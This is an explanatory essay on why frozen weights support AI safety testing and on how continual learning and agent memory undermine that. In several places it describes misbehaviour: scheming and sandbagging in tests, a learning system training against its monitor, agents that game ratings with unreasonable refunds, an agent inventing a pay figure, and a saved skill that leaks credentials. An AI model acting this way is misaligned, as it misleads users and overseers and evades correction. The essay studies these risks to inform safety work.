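# Frozen model weights as a safety property, and the commercial pressure to give them up

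## What is fixed when an AI model is released

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to text. Developers set the weights during training, and in nearly all current products the weights are then frozen, meaning they do not change while people use the model.

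Much of AI safety practice depends on a model's weights staying fixed after release. Developers and government institutes do most of their testing before release, and their results apply to the product people use only if it hasn't changed since. Developers keep weights fixed more because of practical constraints than because of safety policy. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that changing a large model's weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and technically awkward. Networks that train on new material also tend to lose some of their earlier abilities.

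### From training to release

During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and hold a conversation. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, post-training and extra computation at the time of use now account for a growing share of the improvement in these systems. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

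During training, the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at particular moments, and eventually picks one to release. Unlike training, using the model does not change the weights. The computer reads them, passes the input through them and produces a reply token by token.

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) draws attention to the freezing step. Because the weights are fixed before testing starts, the tests of capability and behaviour run before release (pre-deployment assessment) apply to the same model that users later get. To improve the model, the developer gathers feedback, then trains, tests and releases a new version, so no version is trained while it is in use.

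Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives each model an identifier that software developers put in their requests. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier refers to one snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not change, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Some older models have shorter names that point to whichever dated snapshot is most recent, so the model behind those names can change. OpenAI also sells dated snapshots and retires them on a timetable. Its *Deprecations* page gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-5 snapshot of August 7, 2025, and commits the company to at least six months' notice for generally available models.

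These promises cover only access through a programming interface, and outsiders have few means of checking how often a company changes the model behind a consumer app. They also cover only copies that the developer runs itself. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and anyone who has a copy can resume training it at any time.

### The model and the system around it

An AI product can change even if its model's weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) follows the common distinction between an AI model, which infers outputs from inputs, and an AI system, which consists of one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects them. In a commercial assistant, the system includes instructions that the company places before every conversation, filters that screen requests and replies,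 tools such as a web browser or a program that can run code, and often stored notes about the user.

The software and permissions around a model's weights can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns its customers that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing among likely next tokens) may all change under the same model identifier, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Larger differences can come from tools and permissions. A coding model that can only suggest text cannot delete a customer's database, but the same weights can if they are connected to a program with the right permissions.

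### Four levels of learning in use

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify AI systems by whether experience changes them and, if so, where the change is stored. In their notation, x is the input that a user or tool has just supplied, and z is the system's internal state, which may include earlier messages, saved notes and the weights themselves. The system samples its output from a probability distribution that depends on both, written p(· | z, x), so its replies can vary even when z and x stay the same.

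A learning system has an internal state, z, that changes after each exchange according to a rule that takes in the latest input, the system's own output and any feedback. In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the probability of any given answer depends only on the question, not on who asks it or when.

The Oxford Martin essay's invented coding assistant, CodeBot, can illustrate all four levels. Suppose CodeBot's training data ended in January, and in March the maintainers of a popular software library renamed one of its functions.

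At the first level, the model's weights are frozen. A programmer asks CodeBot for code, it uses the old name, and she corrects it. Her next request doesn't include the correction, so CodeBot uses the old name again, as it would after a hundred corrections.

Ordinary chat products work at the second level, in-context learning. The system keeps the conversation so far in the context window, the text that the model reads before each reply. Because the correction is now in that text, CodeBot uses the new name for the rest of the session. When she opens a new session the next morning, z is back in its starting state and CodeBot uses the old name again.

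The third level adds storage that persists between sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this storage-based continual learning, though memory-based learning is a plainer name. CodeBot writes a note about the renamed function to a file and reads the file at the start of each session. The weights stay as the developer released them, and deleting the note removes what CodeBot learned. Memory features in chat apps and files of reusable instructions for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) also belong to this level. Adding to the file does not prove that the system has learned anything useful. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a gain must last despite delay and interference, remain open to revision when the facts change, and carry over to tasks beyond the remembered episodes.

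At the fourth level, parameter-based or weight-based learning, the programmer's correction becomes training material and an algorithm adjusts the weights after release. CodeBot now produces the new name without a note to prompt it. Nobody can remove the lesson by editing a file, and the adjustment may also have changed CodeBot's answers to questions unrelated to the library. After six months of such corrections, its weights differ from those the testers examined. Drift is the accumulated difference between a system's current behaviour and that of the tested version. It can also arise at the second and third levels, because z also changes there, but the released weights remain unchanged and available.

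By this scheme, nearly every chat assistant on sale has frozen weights but is not a frozen system, because it at least takes account of earlier messages in the conversation. The term "continual learning" is also used in two senses. The Oxford Martin essay, by Fazl Barez, reserves it for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory features. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who include Barez, apply it to all three levels above the frozen one. The wider sense is more useful here, so continual learning will mean any mechanism by which a released system's behaviour keeps changing with its experience.

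A product can combine these levels, and it can learn for one person or for everyone. If CodeBot keeps separate notes or weights for each customer, the developer soon has as many versions of CodeBot as customers. If it pools their corrections in a single model, one customer's habits spread to all the others. In-context and memory-based learning are already widely used. Weight-based learning is mostly at the research stage, even at the largest companies. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google Research method, published in October 2026, that would move what a model learns in use into its weights during scheduled offline periods.

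### New versions and customer fine-tuning

Weights also change when a developer releases a new version or a customer orders fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave both out of their definition because each is a one-off change that somebody decides to make, not the continuous, automatic adaptation to experience that interests them.

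For example, a company might want CodeBot to follow its house style. With fine-tuning, the company collects examples of approved code and the provider trains a separate copy of CodeBot on them. The new weights also stay fixed, and the company can test them before putting them to work. With weight-based learning, CodeBot would pick up the house style, and anything else in the stream of corrections, while staff were using it, so the company couldn't test the changes first.

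Customer fine-tuning has been a standard commercial service, but OpenAI is winding down its self-serve version. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

The line between frequent releases and continual learning is less firm than the definitions suggest. A developer that retrained its model every night on the day's conversations and published the result each morning would technically be releasing versions. The Oxford Martin essay raises the question of whether a model becomes a new version after learning from a million interactions, or only after ten million. The label seems to matter less than whether the process produces a finished checkpoint that somebody can examine, and whether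 anyone does examine it before users get it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that this loss can be abrupt and severe, and they call it catastrophic forgetting.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model, with two million weights, on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, describe a similar loss at larger scale. In an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 coped badly with later names and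 words such as "Covid-19". Updating it on newer articles cut its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 10 per cent for 2018 and 2019 but raised it by 5 per cent on all the earlier years. With every year counted equally, the updated model performed worse than the original.

Retraining from scratch on old and new data together avoids forgetting, but it takes a great deal of computation. Methods that use less must balance learning new material against retaining the old, which is called the stability-plasticity trade-off. After enough training, some networks have the opposite problem and can no longer learn new tasks at all.

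Developers can partly control how steep the trade-off is. Marek and colleagues repeated their four-task experiment, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model, had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. This technique, called replay, eliminated forgetting, but it is limited by the size of the network. The researchers pretrained small models on English and Spanish text and then trained them further on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens of text per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full, and could improve in one language only by losing some of the other. Smaller training steps also reduced forgetting but made training longer.

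Small steps are one kind of bounded update, a change limited in size or location so that the system stays near its tested version. Limiting only the location does little to guarantee this. When Marek and colleagues trained a model of 205 million weights on mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more with a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights than with ordinary fine-tuning.

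Commercial models forget less during further training than the toy experiments would suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training, on 12 public benchmarks. Because an average score can hide the loss of one fact behind the gain of another, the study counted the questions that a model had answered correctly before and got wrong afterwards, with an allowance for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though heavier on culture and general knowledge, and larger models tended to forget less. The study covered only models that developers had chosen to publish, so it would have missed training runs that went badly. None of the models had learned from an open-ended stream of user conversations, which is the case that matters for learning in use.

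The problem is also unsolved for models of moderate size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the damage to the part of the network that scores possible output tokens, specifically its entries for tokens that rarely occur in the new data. Changing a single training setting for that part removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in the seven stable configurations, across models of up to 12 billion weights. Editing the affected entries after training recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss.

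A network can also forget its safety training. CodeBot's refusal to write malware is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of programming languages, and, as the Oxford Martin essay points out, there is no barrier between the two.

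## The argument that fixed weights make a model safer to deploy

A model whose weights stay fixed after release cannot lose its safety training through further learning. This is one part of a broader argument that fixed weights make a model safer to deploy. People who rely on the argument seldom set it out in full, but it has five premises:

1. The version that testers examine is the version that people use.
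2. A result found on one copy of the model holds for every copy.
3. What a fixed model can do has a ceiling, which determined testers can estimate.
4. The effects of a session disappear when it ends, or the operator can wipe them.
5. Safety training is the last change that anyone makes to the model.

If all five hold, what a developer learns about a model before release stays true of it until the next version. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' notation, testers try many inputs, x, with the internal state, z, at its starting value. A frozen system still has that value when it goes on sale, so only an input that the testers didn't try can produce behaviour they could not have seen. In a system that learns, z will also have changed, so an input that was harmless in the tests may no longer be harmless.

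The argument is that a fixed model is safer than the same model with learning switched on. It doesn't show that a fixed model is safe, because a fixed model that is dangerous at release will stay dangerous for as long as people use it.

### How the assumption came to light

Developers froze weights for practical reasons such as catastrophic forgetting, and the safety benefits were a by-product. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also cites catastrophic forgetting to explain why current models change so little. Testing methods, documentation and much of safety research later developed around models that did not change, and few people saw a need to state that assumption explicitly.

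An early exception is *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which lists fixed weights among the conditions for arguing that an AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan gave this condition more prominence in 2025 with *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at CoLLAS, a conference on lifelong learning agents. She told an audience that was trying to make models learn continually that many methods of evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) assume a single static model.

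In slides she updated in February 2026, Chan discusses the testing behind a system card and reinforcement learning from feedback. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, test results and known faults. In reinforcement learning from feedback, ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Developers do both the testing and this training before release, assuming the model will not change afterward, and both cost too much to repeat continually.

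In January 2026, Fazl Barez extended the point to government testing and regulation in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Samuel Knoche extended it to alignment research in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* Knoche argued that it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed function behaves safely on every input, and that a function that rewrites its own weights during use makes the problem qualitatively harder. That June, Subramani and Arike took up his concern in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls what developers stand to lose the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures.

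### Tests, documents and monitors

Government testers rely on the released model being the one they tested. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay, Barez breaks a national safety institute's work into four steps. The institute receives a model, tests it and reports on its capabilities and risks, and the developer then releases the model or holds it back. The report describes the product only if the developer releases the same model that the institute tested. Barez doubts that such reports influence developers much, but their accuracy depends on this condition regardless of their influence.

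System cards and the records that businesses build up around a model also depend on its weights staying fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a study of compressed models whose weights are stored as small whole numbers, lists what a released checkpoint accumulates before it is retired: a benchmark report, a review by a red team (people who attack a system to find its faults), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. All of them refer to one exact set of stored numbers. The paper treats the loss of this certification as the main drawback of letting such a model learn in use, ahead of the computing time required.

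A popular model runs as many copies, and because they share the same weights, a developer can test a few and draw conclusions about all of them. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations that resemble real use and see no serious failure. They can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails in fewer than one in a thousand such conversations, since a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 3,000. That estimate holds for every copy as long as the weights, the surrounding software and the pattern of use stay the same. If each customer's copy learned separately, the estimate would apply only to the weights they all started with.

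By the same arithmetic, a model with a clean result could still fail in just under one conversation in a thousand, which is almost 100,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. Copies that share weights also share faults, so a prompt that gets past one copy's refusals will probably get past the others'.

Some of the monitors that developers run alongside a model are tuned to its weights. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and flags signs of trouble, such as a dangerous request. The developer trains the probe on the activity of one version, so its accuracy depends on later activity having the same pattern. According to Chan, probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, at a fraction of the cost. She says they might still work on a model that keeps learning, but that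 nobody had yet tried this and they would probably not be enough.

Fixed weights also matter for the monitor. In trusted monitoring, a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger, untrusted one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours keeping the monitor's weights fixed even if the stronger model learns, because changes to the monitor would weaken the grounds for trusting it. The post also warns that a learning system that saw the monitor's scores would in effect be training to get past it. A frozen system with no memory can't carry what it learns about the monitor from one session to the next.

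Interpretability, the study of how a network produces its behaviour internally, also depends on fixed weights. Researchers look for features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) and circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task). If a team finds the features behind a frozen model's refusals, the finding holds for every copy until the model is retired. Barez points out that current methods describe a static network, and that researchers have no mature way to follow a feature while the network learns.

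### The inability argument

The claim that testers can estimate a ceiling matters most when a developer has to justify releasing a model. The justification may be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and several other industries now use them.

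Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible safety cases for advanced AI into four kinds of argument. The simplest, the inability argument, is that a system is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The other three rely on restraining the system, on its good behaviour, or on the judgement of a trustworthy AI adviser.

To make the argument, a red team first lists the ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks, chosen so that any system able to cause the harm could also do them. A proxy for helping terrorists to develop a bioweapon might be scoring above 50 per cent on a set of relevant questions. Developers then fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task, to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting misses.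 If the model still fails, they conclude that it can't cause harm in that way.

Testers estimate the most a fixed model can do by fine-tuning a copy on demonstrations of a task and scoring it. The copy has had more help than the released version will get from its users, so its score ought to be an upper limit. Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why it might not be. The model may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations didn't contain, or the training may be too short or fail for technical reasons. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training to hide what it can do.

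A further condition is that systems stay incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period for which the developer proposes to run them. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that can't develop a biological weapon when it is released, but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing. Fixed weights rule this out, because every professor talks to the same model. Deliberate modification is still possible, since somebody who has the weights can train them further, and better software around a model can make it more capable without training. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by demonstrating that the model fails much easier versions of the dangerous task.

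Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers largely relied on "implicit or explicit inability arguments" for the systems of that time, and wrote one out in full for cyberattacks. The template starts from the least sophisticated attack that would still be serious, such as the AI enabling a technical non-expert to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers then test the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The evidence has to show that the model can't raise an attacker to the next level of skill. The British government's AI institute, AISI, which worked on the template, calls it a proof of concept.

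Under the template, the developer must watch for new kinds of attack after release and follow a written procedure for revising the safety case, because nobody can design a proxy task for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in older industries likewise maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. Fixed weights make the safety case easier to maintain, because changes can come only from the model's surroundings.

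Dangerous-capability thresholds follow similar reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case that divides the inability claim into red lines, one for each dangerous ability, with evidence that the system is below every line. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels in this way, with an alert threshold for each. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled tests will be below the critical level too. Fixed weights can't support this assumption for models that don't yet exist.

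DeepMind researchers also produced one of the fullest public examples of an inability argument, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025. They argue that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. It would have to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can, and it would need situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its circumstances. The team ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on leading models of the time, and found no concerning level of either.

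This is an indirect inability argument, in the terms of *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025). A direct argument shows that a model fails at the harmful act when it tries, and an indirect one shows that it lacks a skill the act requires. Both assume that the model does its best in the tests, so deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would invalidate either. Fixed weights don't protect against this, because freezing a model that conceals an ability also preserves that ability.

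*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, spent three months examining DeepMind's argument as applied to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" in the central claim meant the language model alone or included long-term memory, tools and other supporting software. They also recommended that reviewers obtain a justification for how long a safety case stays valid, and that DeepMind's case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. What the claim covers and how long the case stays valid are easier to settle for a frozen model used by itself, because nothing is attached to it and it doesn't change between tests.

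The reviewers also found weaknesses unrelated to whether the weights change. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though no one had hidden anything. And they pointed out that the case depends on the model lacking some abilities that DeepMind has commercial reasons to build, since situational awareness makes an AI product more useful.

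DeepMind doesn't expect the argument to last indefinitely. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes inability as a solid basis for a safety case while it holds. But models will probably pass tests for general prerequisites such as stealth before they can do any specific kind of harm, and the company will then need other evidence. Clymer and colleagues had similarly rated the inability argument strong in the confidence it can give but weak in how far it extends to more powerful systems. An AI that could do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, and no test could then show that it lacked them.

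Until that point, fixed weights would also let one company's safety case support another's. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reused DeepMind's case in a hypothetical scenario where a robotics company is deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write software for robots that work beside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit if developers supplied a ready-made safety case for the model, which they don't currently do. A customer could base its own safety case on the developer's only if the model stayed as described.

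### The last-mover advantage

The inability argument is about what a model can do. Once a model is capable of serious harm, safety depends more on what it is disposed to do and on the restrictions around it, and the order in which developers make changes starts to matter. Safety training currently makes the final changes to the weights, which gives it a last-mover advantage.

Fixed weights make a model safer to deploy because later training can undo earlier training, even when nobody intends it. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. During development, the company can guard against such effects by choosing the training material. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of removing exercises that reward bad behaviour and adding ones that reinforce the model's intended character. A model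 that kept learning after deployment would get much of its training from its users' work, which nobody would have chosen with safety in mind.

The order of events also protects the concepts that safety training relies on. Knoche points out that a developer trains a model's rules using the model's existing internal representations, including its concepts of deception and harm. If later learning changed those concepts, the model might keep its rule against causing harm but no longer recognise some harmful requests as harmful. Frozen weights keep the rule and the concept as they were when the developer tested them together.

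Fixed weights also help data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites 2025 research by O'Brien and colleagues that found filtering to be the strongest current defence against harmful fine-tuning. A frozen model can still read the missing material if a user pastes it into a conversation, but it can take in only a limited amount that way and keeps none of it afterwards. A model that learns in use could acquire the material piece by piece, and a filter that judged each piece separately might pass them all.

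Fixed weights give only a limited safety advantage, because users still act after the developer does. Every prompt influences the reply, and a skilful prompt can defeat a refusal without altering the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also retrain them. Clymer and colleagues describe two further problems that fixed weights leave in place for any argument based on a model's good behaviour. The first is distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing. If millions of users together put more effort into getting round a model's refusals than the testers did, they will probably find some ways that the testers missed. The second is the black swan, an input too rare to come up in testing but common enough to come up in use.

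### A model with no memory or connections

The premises are easiest to check on a simple system, such as a translation model that a hospital might run on 200 laptops with no internet connection. Staff type in a sentence and the model returns it in the patient's language. The program has no tools, keeps no notes, and clears the conversation after each patient. The hospital cannot train the model.

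Here a technician can confirm the first two premises by comparing the digital fingerprint of the file on each laptop with that of the file the developer tested. Clearing the conversation satisfies the fourth, so a patient who talks the model into producing nonsense doesn't affect the next patient's translation. Safety training was the last change, because the hospital can't change the model. The ceiling is still an estimate, but testers can reproduce the whole system in a laboratory and try to get the model to do something harmful. The system can only produce text for a member of staff to read.

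*Learning on the Job* (2026) supports the idea that such a model does not become more capable with use. It tested AI agents on the same tasks over repeated trials, using two models with frozen weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Without a memory, the agents' success rate stayed flat. Agents that could save lessons from earlier attempts started at the same level and improved as their notes built up. The experiment measured usefulness rather than danger, but the result should also apply to harmful skills, since a model that can't retain lessons can't build up those skills either.

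Even in the hospital, the argument has limits. The testers may have missed a rare sentence that the model mistranslates dangerously, and all 200 laptops will then make the same mistake. The staff also keep learning after the weights are frozen, and one of them may find a way to misuse the model that the red team never considered.

The hospital's circumstances will change too, and some researchers reject the argument altogether for this reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, acknowledges that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively before release and catalogue its failures. But it argues that because conditions always change, a fixed system either becomes less safe or needs people to step in, which has risks of its own. *R²AI* (2025) likewise describes frozen models as brittle against new kinds of attack.

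*Position* gives fixed systems too much credit on testing, since nobody can try every prompt on a language model. Its point about change is sound, but change affects how well the model suits its surroundings, while the original test results still describe the model accurately. How much this matters depends on how quickly the surroundings change and how long a new version takes. When a new drug comes onto the market, the hospital's translation model may get its name wrong until the developer trains an update. The developer can test that update before any patient depends on it.

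## How far fixed weights limit what a system can become

The hospital's translation model is easy to check because it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and can only produce text. Most commercial assistants use long conversation histories, save notes between sessions and operate other software. Their weights are also fixed, but their behaviour and abilities in use may differ a good deal from what testers saw.

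### Long conversations

Earlier messages in a conversation can affect how safely a model answers later ones. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed sampled conversations to 101 steps, repeating each combination of model and prompt 50 times. In one case nearly all early replies were safe, but by step 11 only about 45 per cent were. The lowest rate in the study was 15 per cent, for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

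Worsening requests don't seem to fully explain the decline in the model's replies. After 30 to 40 steps, the messages on the user's side became safer. If the model were responding only to the latest message, its replies should then have recovered, but they did not. The study doesn't claim that the accumulated conversation was the only cause.

Conversations without an attacker can have similar effects. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of child safety, several models gave worse answers as follow-up questions continued on subjects such as family, self-harm and health, while their answers to harmless questions stayed about as good. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) included medical questions where the right response was to reject every answer offered. When the user suggested the wrong answers one at a time,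 instead of listing them together, the rate at which models correctly rejected them all fell by an average of 32.4 percentage points on one set of questions. The rate fell most for the larger models, partly because the smaller ones were already close to guessing.

Long sessions can make a model refuse more often or less often. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the input of AI agents with extra text and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, with large increases in some models. A short test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse in a long session.

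These effects at least end with the session, and testers can hold long conversations with the model. But they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. If a user has ten plausible things to say at each turn, there are ten billion possible conversations of ten turns. The study of adversarial conversations could explore every branch only at shallow depths and had to sample deeper ones.

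### Notes that outlast the session

Memory features remove the protection of a session ending. OpenAI added saved memories to ChatGPT in April 2024. The model wrote them during a conversation, usually after a cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on users' chat history since April 2025, without needing a cue. The 2026 version combines many conversations into one picture of the user and updates it over time, so a note about a planned trip becomes a note about a past one.

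Anthropic uses the same name, dreaming, for a feature aimed at businesses that build AI agents. It announced the feature at its developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that a scheduled job reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists the patterns the job looks for, including recurring mistakes, workflows several agents have settled on, and preferences a team shares. Developers can review the changes first or let the system make them automatically.

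Stored experience can weaken a model's refusals without any change to its weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, using a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model with published weights. Over three rounds of work on a standard set of software bugs, the agent condensed its experience into written strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The strategies cut its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and raised the success rate of the harmful requests from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the strategies, the remaining 25 per cent of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

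In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of past cases and the ratings it received. Its safety was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The team scored the agent on only ten queries at a time, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop can be traced in the logs to that one incident.

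Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 case histories by hand and gave them to leading models as memories. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had previously earned good feedback over the one that served the user or the business. One model, acting as a medical agent, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe response. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, helped only partly, raising the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent.

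These results don't show whether the damage came from the content of the notes or just from the extra length. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. Agents built on seven models saved lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then were tested on harmful requests. All seven became less safe on all three safety benchmarks. For five of the models, the researchers also ran a control that replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on a test of web-browsing agents.

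| Model | No saved lessons | Saved lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length did little by itself, so the lessons must account for most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which a saved lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to complete a task, and this seems to have made the agents more inclined to act when they should have refused. In 18 to 39 per cent of the cases from the household tests, however, the lesson had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which made the agent more able to do harm by letting it finish a harmful task it had previously failed. Saving records of refusals as well made the agents safer, but they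 then refused more harmless requests.

Laboratory tasks compress what an office assistant would go through over months. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first ran an email agent on 20 months of one mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The number of unsafe replies rose, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

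They therefore tested the agent with the same 40 messages after every 200 interactions, replaying the interactions and freezing the memory before each test. They ran each message with and without the memory and counted a violation only if it occurred only with the memory and they could trace it to something stored. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violation rates rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for memory designs that searched widely through old material. For a design that kept only recent exchanges, the rate mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. These rates are much higher than users would meet in practice, because the test messages were ones that had caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen messages gave the same upward trend at lower rates.

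Nobody attacked the agent in these experiments. In one case, a memory system processed two authorised emails about severance pay, one giving £15,000 to employee A and the other £25,000 to employee B. It stored a summary saying that European staff received between £15,000 and £25,000. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that was in neither email.

Agents can also save skills, which are written procedures that they look up and follow in later tasks. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically at set points in a programmer's work) that sends local configuration files to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard Git hooks on a fresh copy of the project. This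 request would be safe without the saved skill, but with it the agent writes a hook that sends out the file where programmers often keep passwords.

To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues gave agents sequences of 21 tasks and wiped everything except the skill library after each one. Nine of the tasks were malicious by design, and the last three were harmless. Unsafe skills appeared in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 the harm carried over into the final, harmless tasks. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the study doesn't measure how much the problem varies between models. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also uses Shao and colleagues' method to compare models' rates of unsafe responses with and without accumulated memory.

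### Reading and deleting the notes

The main reply to these concerns is that people can read the notes an agent keeps. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as ordinary files that developers can export, edit through the API, or restore to an earlier version. A log records the agent and session each memory came from. If an agent has learned something dangerous, its operator can find and remove the entry, or wipe the store and return to the model that the testers examined. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making persistence "minimal, reviewable, and revocable" by default, with controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories.

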